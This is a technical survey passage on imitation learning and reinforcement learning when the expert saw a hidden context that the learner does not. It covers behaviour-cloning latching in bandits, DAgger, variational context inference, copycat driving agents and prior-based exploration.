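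That warning applies especially to recordings that include rewards. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers a source domain, where the data arose, and a target domain, where the policy will act. It distinguishes the average reward recorded after an action from the reward that would follow if an agent simply took that action. In the one-step example, all 90 recordings of $a$ would show a reward of 1 because the expert took $a$ only where it paid, but an agent that always took $a$ once deployed would earn 0.2. CTS avoids this error because it takes only states and actions from the recordings and learns rewards from its own experience.

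The deployed policy in that 2026 work does not see the hidden factor. The same is true in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024), which turns demonstrations into a prior for learning by trial and error but assumes the same mix of contexts in the data and in use. CTS addresses the case where the context is missing from the recordings but visible to the agent, which has received much less attention. Anyone who tries CTS should therefore also train an agent without the recordings and compare the two agents' rewards in each context, because an average over all contexts could hide a group of patients for whom the recordings made things worse.

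## Imitating when the agent never sees the context

Suppose the dressing robot has no access to the patient's chart and gets no score for its work. It still has the history of the current episode, which includes the positions and forces it has measured and the pulls it has made. A trembling arm soon affects those measurements, so a policy that takes the whole history as input could infer the impairment and then act as the expert would. The simplest way to build such a policy is to clone the expert using histories instead of single states. This often fails because the clone treats its own earlier actions as if the expert, who knew the context, had chosen them.

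### A bandit with five arms

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the fault with a five-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly pulls one of five levers, or arms. One arm is better than the others, and the context is which arm that is. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. A pull succeeds with probability 3/4 on the best arm and 1/4 on any other. The imitator sees the pulls and successes, but nobody tells it which arm is best or that success is the goal.

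Consider 500 recordings in which the expert pulls arm 3 first. Because the expert knew the context, arm 3 is right in 300 of them, and 75 of those 300 first pulls fail. In the other 200 recordings, 150 first pulls fail. So when the expert's first pull of arm 3 fails, arm 3 is right in 75 of 225 cases, or one third.

Suppose an agent that doesn't know the context pulls arm 3 first in 500 episodes. Arm 3 is right in only 100 of them, and 25 of those 100 pulls fail. Of the other 400 pulls, 300 fail. Arm 3 is therefore right in 25 of the 325 episodes where the first pull fails, or 1/13.

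A clone learns the first figure from the recordings and applies it to its own pulls, where the second is correct. After one failed pull of arm 3, the probability it implicitly gives to arm 3 being right should fall from 1/5 to 1/13, but it rises to 1/3, and every further failure raises it again.

| Failed pulls of the same arm | Clone's belief in that arm | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
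| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |

The difference comes from how the clone updates the odds that the arm it pulled is the right one, which start at 1 to 4. A failure is a third as likely on the right arm as on a wrong one, so each failure should multiply the odds by 1/3. But the clone also multiplies them by 6 for the pull itself, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the right one, so each failed pull doubles the odds. Without the factor of 6, the clone's belief would be correct.

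The result is latching, which Ortega and colleagues illustrate with three runs of 20 pulls each. The policy in these runs makes the same inferences as the clone, and arm 1 is the correct arm. In one run it pulled arm 3 19 times, although only five pulls succeeded. In another it mostly pulled arm 2, and in the third it settled on arm 1. A policy with the correct belief tried more arms at first and favoured arm 1 by the end of all three of its runs.

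A clone that has become certain of a wrong arm acts as the expert would if that arm were right. It therefore succeeds on 30% of its pulls, compared with 55% for the expert and 35% for a player who picks arms at random.

### Conditioning and intervention

In statistics, conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about whatever caused it. Intervening means setting the action from outside, which cuts its link to those causes. An agent that can't see the context sets its own actions in this second sense. For a history $h_t$ of states and actions, the two beliefs about the context $x$ are

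$$P_{\text{cond}}(x \mid h_t) \propto \rho(x)\,\nu(s_0 \mid x)\prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, x)\,P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, x),$$
$$P_{\text{int}}(x \mid h_t) \propto \rho(x)\,\nu(s_0 \mid x)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, x).$$

They differ only in the expert's action probabilities $\pi_E$. In both cases, the agent then averages the expert's choices over its belief:

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_x P(x \mid h_t)\,\pi_E(a \mid s_t, x).$$

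Past actions still matter when the agent treats them as interventions, because it learns little from a failure unless it knows which arm failed. The agent learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

Ortega and colleagues give an even smaller example, with a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model of the expert's data isn't given the prize's location, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability one to finding the prize, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions.

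Cloning trains an agent to predict what the expert will do next, and conditioning is the right method for that. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to clone the expert in the five-armed bandit. The network closely matched the conditional policy. It predicted well on the expert's trajectories but did much worse than the expert when it chose the arms itself. A larger network or more recordings would only bring a clone closer to that policy, and its score on held-out recordings would improve as it got closer.

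Ortega and colleagues explain why an agent generally can't be trained on its own choices using only the old recordings. If the agent picks arm 2 where the recording shows arm 3, the recording no longer shows what the expert would have done next. Another recording that begins with arm 2 may come from a different context. Even a dataset with every possible sequence has this problem, so some assumption about the hidden context is necessary.

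### When a wrong belief keeps itself alive

Whether a clone latches onto its first arm depends on the bandit. Swamy and colleagues, again using five arms, varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong. Over 100 trials, they checked after 2,000 steps whether the learner made more mistakes than the expert. A learner that used the interventional belief matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The clone matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change in either error rate could turn success into failure. Where it failed, it repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right in only a fifth of episodes.

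A short calculation, which is not in these papers, locates the boundary. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert pulls the right arm, $q$ the probability for each other arm, and $s$ the chance of success on the right arm, with $1-s$ on the others. Suppose the clone is nearly certain of a wrong arm. With each pull, the logarithm of the odds of that arm against the truly right one changes on average by

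$$(p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q} \;-\; (p+q)(2s-1)\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If $p > q$ and $s > 1/2$, this is positive, and the wrong belief grows on average, exactly when $p/q$ is larger than $s/(1-s)$. In the worked example, $p/q$ is 6 and $s/(1-s)$ is 3, so the clone can get stuck permanently. The same inequality determines whether a single failure raises the clone's belief in the arm it just pulled.

| Expert pulls the right arm | $p/q$ | Success rate on the right arm above which the clone escapes |
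|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 86% |
| 80% | 16 | 94% |
| 96% | 96 | 99% |

A more reliable expert is therefore harder to clone, because each of its actions reveals more about the context. When Vuorio and colleagues varied the noise in both the expert and the environment, the conditional policy matched the expert only where the expert was noisier than the environment. A skilled nurse who responds consistently to a patient's impairment would be hard to clone if the sensors gave noisy readings of the arm.

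### What on-policy imitation can guarantee

Cloning is an off-policy method, since it learns only from histories that the expert produced. On-policy methods also train on histories that the agent's own actions produce. Swamy and colleagues compare the two through the average imitation gap, the difference between the expert's and the agent's reward per step over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\text{AIG}(\pi, T) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,x)\right]\right).$$

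Their guarantees require the context to become identifiable, meaning that a long enough history is as useful as the context itself for judging actions. Mistakes must also be recoverable, meaning that the expert could recover from any one mistake at a total cost of at most a constant $H$. The table gives their bounds on the gap as episode length goes to infinity.

| Type of method | Limit on the average gap |
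|---|---|
| On-policy, with the expert's actions on the agent's histories | error remaining late in the episode, times $H$ |
| On-policy, matching the agent's histories to the expert's | error remaining late in the episode |
| Cloning | sum of the errors at all steps |

An agent that can't see the context has to guess at first. With an on-policy method, these early errors drop out of the long-run average, so the agent does as well as the expert if its late error goes to zero. With cloning, the early errors stay in the sum that bounds the gap between the agent and the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that for some problems the gap can be about as large as this whole sum, even when the clone's prediction error on the expert's histories vanishes over time.

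They also tested the theory on two simulated running robots. In HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In Ant, the learner found out the target speed at step 200. Each learner received either the current state or the last five steps. On average over four runs, the clones performed worse with the longer input. DAgger, an on-policy method, did not decline sharply with the longer input, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. This was a small test, with four runs and five steps of history, but the direction of the results agrees with the theory.

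### Asking the expert about the agent's own histories

DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the agent act and asks the expert at each step what it would have done there. The answers join the training data, the agent learns from the enlarged set, and the process repeats. DAgger was designed for state shift, since the answers cover situations that the expert would never have reached alone. When the context is hidden, it also corrects the agent's belief about that context.

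In the bandit, the agent's own first pull of arm 3 failed in 325 episodes, and arm 3 was the right arm in 25 of them. Asked for the next pull, the expert names arm 3 in about 15 of those 25 episodes and about 30 of the other 300, which is 14% of the 325. In the 225 recordings where the expert's own first pull of arm 3 failed, the expert chose arm 3 next in about 60, or 27%. An agent that fits the expert's answers in its own episodes learns the 14% rate, which is the rate that follows from the interventional belief. The agent doesn't need to be told about interventions, because its choices in its own episodes are unrelated to the context.

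Ortega and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure they call counterfactual teaching. The agent's own action goes into the history, but the agent is trained to predict the action the expert would have taken. They point out that when nothing is hidden, DAgger helps less as the agent learns to predict the expert exactly. When the context is hidden, the agent still needs to query the expert, no matter how large the model is or how much data it has.

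This approach requires an expert who knows the context and stays available while the agent makes mistakes. That is easy to arrange when the expert is a program in a simulator, as with robots whose teacher sees more than they do. In a hospital, a nurse would have to stand beside the dressing robot and say how he or she would pull at each moment, even while the robot did something else. The nurse may also have to take over for safety, which changes the histories that the agent learns from.

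### Inferring the context without further questions

Vuorio and colleagues replace the questions with practice in the environment, without a reward. Their method has three parts:

1. The agent explores with a policy that doesn't depend on the true context. An inference network learns to summarise each history as a belief about a hidden variable $\hat{x}$, and a second network learns to predict the next state from the current state, the action and $\hat{x}$.
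2. The trained inference network estimates $\hat{x}$ for each expert recording. A policy then learns by ordinary cloning to predict the expert's action from the state and $\hat{x}$.
3. In use, the agent alternates between updating its belief about $\hat{x}$ and acting as the expert would under that belief.

The networks in the first part learn by variational inference, a standard way to fit models with unobserved variables. At step $t$, training maximises

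$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat{x})\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\hat{x} \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\hat{x} \mid h_{t-1})\right).$$

The first term is higher when $\hat{x}$ helps to predict what happens next, and the second penalises changes in belief that don't improve the prediction. Because the exploring agent can't see the context, its actions reveal nothing about the context except through their effects, so the network learns the interventional belief.

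They also prove that, in one idealised case, the demonstrations alone are enough. The theorem assumes infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, a context that stays fixed, and recurrence, meaning that every state-action pair comes up infinitely often in each demonstration. One can then estimate the transitions and the expert's policy separately for each demonstration by counting. When the agent acts, it weights each demonstration by how well its transitions fit what the agent has experienced, ignoring how likely the expert was to choose the same actions. It then follows the mixture of the expert's policies with those weights.

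Recurrence is a severe condition, because an expert who always pulled the correct arm would never show how the other arms respond in that context. Cloning is most prone to latching when the expert is nearly deterministic, which is also when the recordings are furthest from satisfying recurrence. Vuorio and colleagues outline an offline version of their algorithm but describe it as harder to train, and their main experiments use exploration.

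In the bandit, their method converged to the interventional policy over episodes of 100 pulls, with results averaged over ten runs. They also tried three control tasks, with five or six runs each. A lunar lander had its left and right engine controls swapped in some episodes, a HalfCheetah had an unknown target speed, and an Ant had an unknown destination. The plain clone did much worse than an imitator that could see the context. Their method clearly beat the clone in all three tasks and matched DAgger in two. It came close to DAgger in Ant, where an agent may set off in the wrong direction and need to recover.

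Generative adversarial imitation learning, the distribution-matching method described earlier, should also work in theory because it is on-policy. In these experiments it beat the clone only in the lunar lander, where it still did worse than the new method. In the bandit, some deterministic policy is always optimal for the reward its classifier supplies, so the method did not recover an expert who chooses partly at random. Guarantees for on-policy imitation therefore don't mean that every on-policy algorithm will train well.

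These results used an unlimited supply of fresh expert recordings, which nobody has for real patients or drivers. The method also needs recordings whose transitions reveal the missing context, as does any method that reconstructs it.

The three works assume that the mix of contexts is the same in the recordings as in use. A shift in that mix does less harm here than in earlier sections, provided the agent uses the interventional belief and support coverage holds. If arm 3 was right in half of the expert's episodes but is right in only 10% of the agent's, a belief copied from the recordings starts with odds nine times too high. Two failed pulls of arm 3 cancel that error, since each divides the odds by 3. DAgger and the variational method avoid most of the error if the agent practices with the contexts it will meet in use.

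### When history cannot help

Some contexts don't affect anything the agent observes. If every arm in the bandit succeeded half the time, the feedback would be uninformative, and a correct belief would stay at 1/5 forever. Similarly, a robot can't detect a patient's preference for a gentle touch if that preference changes no force or position the robot measures. It can't learn the preference from the patient's satisfaction either, because it receives no reward.

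Swamy and colleagues also exclude hidden factors that change throughout the episode and last only one step each time. If the environment drew a new right arm after every pull, the agent would learn nothing about the next pull from a failure on arm 3. It has a better chance with factors that change slowly, but the methods above don't cover them. Vuorio and colleagues mention a drive through many sections of road, each with its own hidden conditions.

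The context can also matter before the agent has had time to infer it. In another of their examples, human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for invisible ice. A car without the forecast may not detect the ice until it skids. On its first pull in the bandit, even an agent with a perfect method succeeds only 35% of the time, compared with the expert's 55%. Averaged over 2,000 pulls, that loss is negligible, but a dressing robot that strains someone's shoulder with its first tug cannot make up for it later.

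Imitation also doesn't teach an agent to look for information. An expert who already knows the context has no reason to test the patient's arm before pulling, so the recordings contain no such tests. Vuorio and colleagues note that the interventional policy may therefore be slower to identify the context than a policy that explores on purpose.

### Repeated actions in driving

Engineers who cloned human drivers saw the symptom well before this theory was developed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls one form of it the inertia problem. Like the braking car in Spencer and colleagues' example, the clones kept doing what they were already doing. They linked low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. They received only one image and the current speed, but what the driver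 did a moment ago can be inferred from speed. Adding more demonstrations brought diminishing returns.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. They identified which inputs caused the expert's actions by letting the clone practice in the environment or by asking the expert questions.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the behaviour its common name, the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only once, when the light turns green. It therefore scores very well on recordings, but never moves when it controls the car. To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before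 it. In all six simulated robots they tested, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with an error about three times smaller for HalfCheetah and almost 40 times smaller for Humanoid. Clones that copied more earned less reward.

Their remedy trains the policy against an adversary so that the policy's internal features lose information about the previous action, except what that action shares with the next one. It improved performance without further access to the expert or the environment. Swamy and colleagues object that such offline remedies lack guarantees when the context is hidden.

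Copycat behaviour and latching look alike but can have different causes. In the traffic light example, the camera shows everything the driver used, but the clone has learned the wrong rule from it. With better data, it could in principle learn the right one. In the bandit example, the clone latches even though it has learned the best possible rule for predicting the expert. Hiding its past actions would not prevent the latching, because the clone could then no longer tell which arm had failed.

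Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test that separates a car's past motion from its future path. They took the first second of 3,888 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings, and added new destinations, such as a left turn where the driver had gone straight, which gave about 9,100 scenarios. An imitation-based planner reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes but only 31% of the extended set, even though on the extended set it could use whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest to the goal. The added destinations may also be harder to reach, so copying past motion may not explain the whole drop.

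Adding reinforcement learning raised completion on the extended set to 50% and cut the share of stuck cars from 45% to 1%. But it also made the planner considerably less safe, raising collisions from 16% to 22% and the share of scenarios in which cars left the road from 9% to 27%.

### Longer histories in robot policies

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much policies copy their earlier actions by comparing how well the previous action predicts the next one for the policy and for the expert. Older policies, trained to output a single best action, copied more than the experts did. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with actions that depended on earlier ones far less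 than the expert's did.

Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which tripled the average success of policies with long histories. This approach makes sense when the demonstrators used different strategies that all work. For example, a robot that has begun to pass an obstacle on the left should continue on the left. But training this way could make latching worse if the first action was a guess about something only the expert knew.

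Evidence on long histories without such help is mixed. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving a two-armed robot a memory. The table shows success rates on its four real tasks. The last column gives results for a policy that sees only the current view and a few key moments, such as a successful scoop. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks out those moments.

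| Task | Current view only | Full history | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two scoops of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Rebuild a stack of pieces | 6.5% | 21% | 56% |

When given the full history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Mark and colleagues attribute the failures to poor coverage of possible histories in the training data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert recordings contain few histories with mistakes.

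One of their simulated experiments supports this explanation. The robot had to enter a password, and they trained its image-processing network to output the number of buttons pressed so far, which the robot needed to remember. These counts became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned signs of progress that were reliable only when an expert was acting.

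Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about full histories. They trained nearly 200 policies, with histories of up to 92 observations. With a suitable network design and enough demonstrations, success often held steady or improved as the history grew. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to where it started. Policies with long histories did badly when trained on 24 demonstrations and acceptably with 48 or more. Their failures were mostly due to poor pushing, and those that completed the pushing usually chose the correct side. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

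The two groups agree that more data helps. In the mug task, Mark and colleagues found that the full-history policy caught up with the key-moment policy once it had enough demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends diagnosing failed imitation by checking data coverage, the length of histories and action sequences, training choices and deployment shift, rather than blaming supervised learning.

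Scale and better memory have reduced copycat failures in robots, but these experiments provide little evidence about latching on a hidden context. The robot had itself observed the block's starting place and the number of scoops, so a long enough history contained them. When only the expert knew the context, more data still brings a clone closer to the conditional policy, but longer memory helps only if observations reveal the context more strongly than the expert's actions do.

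A developer can test for latching by overriding the agent's first actions in a simulator where the context is known. In the bandit, the developer would force the agent to pull a wrong arm until that arm had failed three times. An agent with the correct belief would then choose that arm again about 10% of the time, and a clone about 43% of the time. A car or a care robot has no such exact figures, but the developer can still force a wrong action and see whether the agent corrects it as the evidence comes in.

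## Using demonstrations to guide trial and error when the context stays hidden

A website that cannot identify its visitors has no access to the context, but it can record their clicks. It can show a page and, if the visitor ignores it, show another. Corrective trajectory sampling doesn't suit this case because it relies on an agent that observes the context. Demonstrations can still show which pages are worth trying first.

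### When trial and error can work

The usual measure of learning by trial and error is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the right policy from the start:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_o}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_x(\pi^*_x) - V_x(\pi_t)\right)\right].$$

Here $V_x(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of one episode in context $x$, $\pi^*_x$ is the best policy for that context, and $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy in episode $t$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent loses as much reward per episode at the end as at the beginning.

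Balazadeh and colleagues show with a two-armed bandit that linear regret can be unavoidable. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, arm 2 does the reverse, and the two contexts are equally likely. Each episode is a single pull, with a newly drawn context. Whatever the agent does, it picks the wrong arm half the time on average, so its expected regret over $T$ episodes is $T/2$. Past rewards don't help because they only give information about earlier contexts. Demonstrations don't help either, since they show each arm half the time.

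If the context stays the same, the first pull reveals it, so the total expected regret is half a reward for any $T$. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore keep the context fixed for all $T$ episodes. Their example is a tutoring program that teaches one student over many lessons without knowing the student's learning style. Human teachers who did know it provided the demonstrations.

### Turning demonstrations into a starting belief

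Their method, ExPerior (short for Experts-as-Priors), uses the recordings to form a prior, which is a belief about the context before any evidence from the current task. It starts with an assumption about how experts choose:

$$p_E(a \mid s; x) \propto \exp\{\beta\, Q_x(s,a)\},$$

where $Q_x(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect in context $x$ after taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. The number $\beta$ measures the expert's competence, and the method treats it as known. If two arms pay 0.75 and 0.25 on average, an expert with $\beta = 0$ picks the better one half the time, one with $\beta = 1$ picks it 62% of the time, and one with $\beta = 10$ picks it 99% of the time.

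Given a candidate prior $\mu$, one can then calculate how probable each recording is. This is its marginal likelihood:

$$P_E(\tau;\mu) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\nu(s_0)\prod_h p_E(a_h \mid s_h; x)\,P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h,x).$$

A good prior makes the recordings probable, but many priors can do so equally well. Suppose each recording is of a perfect expert pulling one arm once, and the expert pulls arm 1 in half the recordings and arm 2 in the other half. Any prior fits if arm 1 and arm 2 are each best with probability one half, because the recordings contain no information about how much better the best arm is.

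The relabelling problem of Theorem 2 does not arise here, because it concerned which action belongs to which observed context, and this agent observes no contexts. The agent can treat each context as a set of rewards, and the assumption about the expert links those rewards to the recorded actions.

Among the priors that fit, ExPerior picks the one that adds the least information to a neutral prior $\mu_0$, such as a uniform one. This is the maximum-entropy principle. The result has the form

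$$\mu(x) \propto \mu_0(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, m_i(x)\Big),$$

where $m_i(x)$ is the probability of recording $i$ in context $x$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from an optimisation. Contexts that explain many recordings gain probability, and the others lose it.

Balazadeh and colleagues choose by hand how much weight to give a good fit relative to staying close to $\mu_0$. This choice can have a large effect. With ten arms, a perfect expert, recordings split evenly between arms 1 and 2, and a $\mu_0$ that treats all arms alike, a weight of 1 on the fit leaves 42% of the belief on the other eight arms, while a weight of 5 leaves about 2%.

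The agent then learns by posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode, it samples a context from its current belief, acts as if that context were the true one, and updates the belief with the rewards it receives. The more likely an option is to be the best under that belief, the more often the agent tries it. The agent does not risk latching, because it treats its own actions as interventions.

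### What the entropy of expert actions measures

How much the demonstrations help depends on how far they narrow the options. Entropy measures this:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that $a$ is the best action, which for perfect experts equals the share of recordings with $a$. If experts always choose the same arm, $H$ is zero and there is nothing left to find out. If they split evenly over two of ten arms, $H$ is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and the agent only has to tell two arms apart. If they split evenly over all ten, $H$ is 2.30, the maximum, and the recordings don't favour any arm.

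Balazadeh and colleagues tested this on bandits with ten arms and 1,500 pulls, using 1,000 demonstrations for each of up to 64 context distributions. The table shows the average regret, where "low" means entropy below 0.8 and "high" means entropy above 1.6. The agent in the last two rows was given the true context distribution.

| Agent | Low entropy | Medium | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerior, prior from the correct family (Beta) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
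| ExPerior, maximum-entropy prior | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| True distribution, exact sampling | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| True distribution, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |

ExPerior did almost as well as an agent that knew the true distribution. The maximum-entropy version has higher regret mainly because it can only sample approximately from its belief, and approximate sampling raises the fully informed agent's regret by about as much. However, this version does not require assuming a form for the prior. When the researchers fitted a normal prior instead of a Beta prior, regret at low entropy rose from 0.7 to 546.5.

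Agents that ignored the demonstrations did about equally well at every entropy level. ExPLORe, a method that assigns optimistic rewards to recorded actions, did worse at medium and high entropy than a comparable agent without demonstrations.

Regret grew almost linearly with entropy. Existing theory suggests slower growth. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) cites an upper bound for posterior sampling proportional to $\sqrt{HKT}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. To explain the difference, Balazadeh and colleagues analyse a simpler algorithm that tries arms in proportion to the experts' choices and drops an arm once another is clearly better. Its regret bound also rises roughly linearly with entropy when there are two arms, but not when there are more. By their formula, if the experts' choices are split evenly over ten arms instead of two, the bound is 20 times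 larger, while entropy is only 3.3 times larger. The linear relation is therefore mostly an experimental finding about bandits.

Entropy is a useful check on a real dataset if it is calculated separately for situations that look alike in the recordings. It can overstate how much the hidden context hurts performance, because experts' actions also vary when they make mistakes or when two actions are equally good. It also doesn't reflect how much better one action is than another. Two arms that swap payoffs of 0.51 and 0.49 when the context changes have the same entropy as two that swap 1 and 0.

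### Longer tasks

In tasks with many steps, exact beliefs are impractical to compute, so ExPerior uses a set of neural networks, each of which estimates the value of every action. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows it. The demonstrations determine the networks' starting values, under the extra assumption that the context does not affect transitions.

One test was Deep Sea, a 30-by-30 grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must reach a goal on the bottom row. The experts knew the goal's column. Averaged over 30 runs, ExPerior beat its competitors in all four versions of the task. Its lead over the same kind of agent without demonstrations was largest when the goal was always in the corner and shrank as the possible goals spread over the whole row, as expected from the entropy argument.

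In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with a patch of weak ice that only the expert can see. The agent receives a reward of −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling through the ice. The table gives the average reward per episode after 90,000 steps, with fairly noisy experts ($\beta = 1$).

| Possible positions of the weak ice | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
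| ExPerior, maximum-entropy prior | 11.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ExPerior, networks fitted directly | 12.0 | 2.1 | 5.4 | −4.3 |
| ExPLORe | −30.7 | −10.6 | −13.0 | 6.0 |
| No demonstrations | −14.4 | −20.6 | −20.4 | −23.3 |
| Best possible | 12.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The ice moves at the start of every episode, whereas the theory assumes a fixed context. The agent can't learn where the ice is, only which route avoids every place it might be. With nine possible positions, that route earns 6.0. An agent that knew the position could average about 12.7, a gap that no amount of learning can close.

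ExPerior's advantage over ExPLORe is also less general than it appears in the table. With nine positions, ExPLORe matched or beat both versions of ExPerior at all four levels of expert competence. When the experts were almost random, ExPLORe earned 6.0, while both versions of ExPerior fell below −22.

### When the mix of contexts shifts

ExPerior assumes that contexts have the same distribution in the demonstrations as when the method is used. Balazadeh and colleagues test its robustness by varying the expert's competence and the form of the prior, but not the mix of contexts.

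To see what a shift could do, suppose there are ten arms, one of which succeeds 3/4 of the time and the others 1/4. The recordings contain only arms 1 and 2, and the prior gives those two 49% each and the others 0.29% each. In use, arm 7 is the best. Each failed pull of arm 1 divides the odds of arm 1 over arm 7 by 3, and each success multiplies them by 3. Arm 1 fails three times in four, so it takes about nine pulls of arm 1, and as many of arm 2, before arm 7 looks as likely as they do. Those pulls earn about nine fewer rewards than pulling arm 7 would have. That loss hardly matters over 1,500 pulls, but a website that gets ten chances before the visitor leaves has too few to recover.

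Liu and Li show that with two actions and two possible models, the worst-case regret of posterior sampling is proportional to $\sqrt{T/p}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true model. If a shift lowers that probability from 50% to 0.5%, regret can be ten times as high.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, look at the average loss over all contexts. Over $H$ pulls, with mean rewards that differ by at most $B$, a wrong prior costs at most

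$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\text{true prior}, \text{assumed prior}) \cdot B,$$

and in the worst case this is tight up to a constant factor. Since no agent can lose more than $HB$, the bound is informative only if the total variation distance is below $1/(2H)$. That is 5% for ten pulls and one in 3,000 for 1,500 pulls. For long tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues point to a different argument: rewards eventually correct the prior if it gives the truth any probability at all.

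But "eventually" can be too late. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) has an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that may succeed 3/4 of the time. The prior gives each risky arm only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good. In $T$ pulls, the agent will almost certainly never try a risky arm, and it learns nothing about them from safe pulls. If a risky arm is in fact good, the agent loses a quarter of a reward per pull throughout the task. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) identifies a related "self-confirming" case in two-armed problems, where an agent with a wrong model settles permanently on one arm or the other, partly by chance.

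Rewards can correct a shifted prior if the actions it recommends produce evidence against it and enough pulls remain to use that evidence. The recordings must also include every context the learner may face, unless the prior assigns some probability to the missing ones. The elimination algorithm assigns them none, since it never tries an arm that no expert chose.

A simple precaution is to reserve part of the belief for a flat prior. In the ten-arm example, reserving a fifth cuts the wasted pulls from about 19 to about 11. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) proposes a more flexible method for imperfect experts. The agent holds a joint belief about the task and the expert's policy, so it can learn from results how far to trust the expert.

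### Logs that need not come from experts

Many organisations have logs of ordinary decisions and their outcomes. The staff who made these decisions varied in ability and knew things the logs omit. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) shows that an agent that treats the logged rewards as its own experience can have more regret than one that ignores them, even if the logged data rank two arms only slightly wrongly.

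A safer approach takes only bounds from the logs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log shows action $a$ in a share $P(a)$ of cases with average reward $\bar r_a$, then

$$P(a)\,\bar r_a \;\leq\; \text{average reward if everyone got } a \;\leq\; P(a)\,\bar r_a + 1 - P(a).$$

The log shows the outcome of $a$ only in the cases where someone chose it. In the other cases the outcome could have been any possible value, so the log can only place limits on the average outcome of $a$. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its optimistic estimate of each arm within such limits. *Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) derives limits for a case close to expert demonstrations, in which the logged choices were optimal given the full context but the learner sees only part of that context.

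These bounds hold only for the population in the log. In the earlier one-step example for the imitation penalty, $a$ appears in 90% of logged cases, always with a reward of 1, so its bounds are 0.9 and 1. But always taking $a$ during deployment earns only 0.2. An agent whose estimate of $a$ can never drop below 0.9 will keep choosing $a$ regardless of the rewards it gets.

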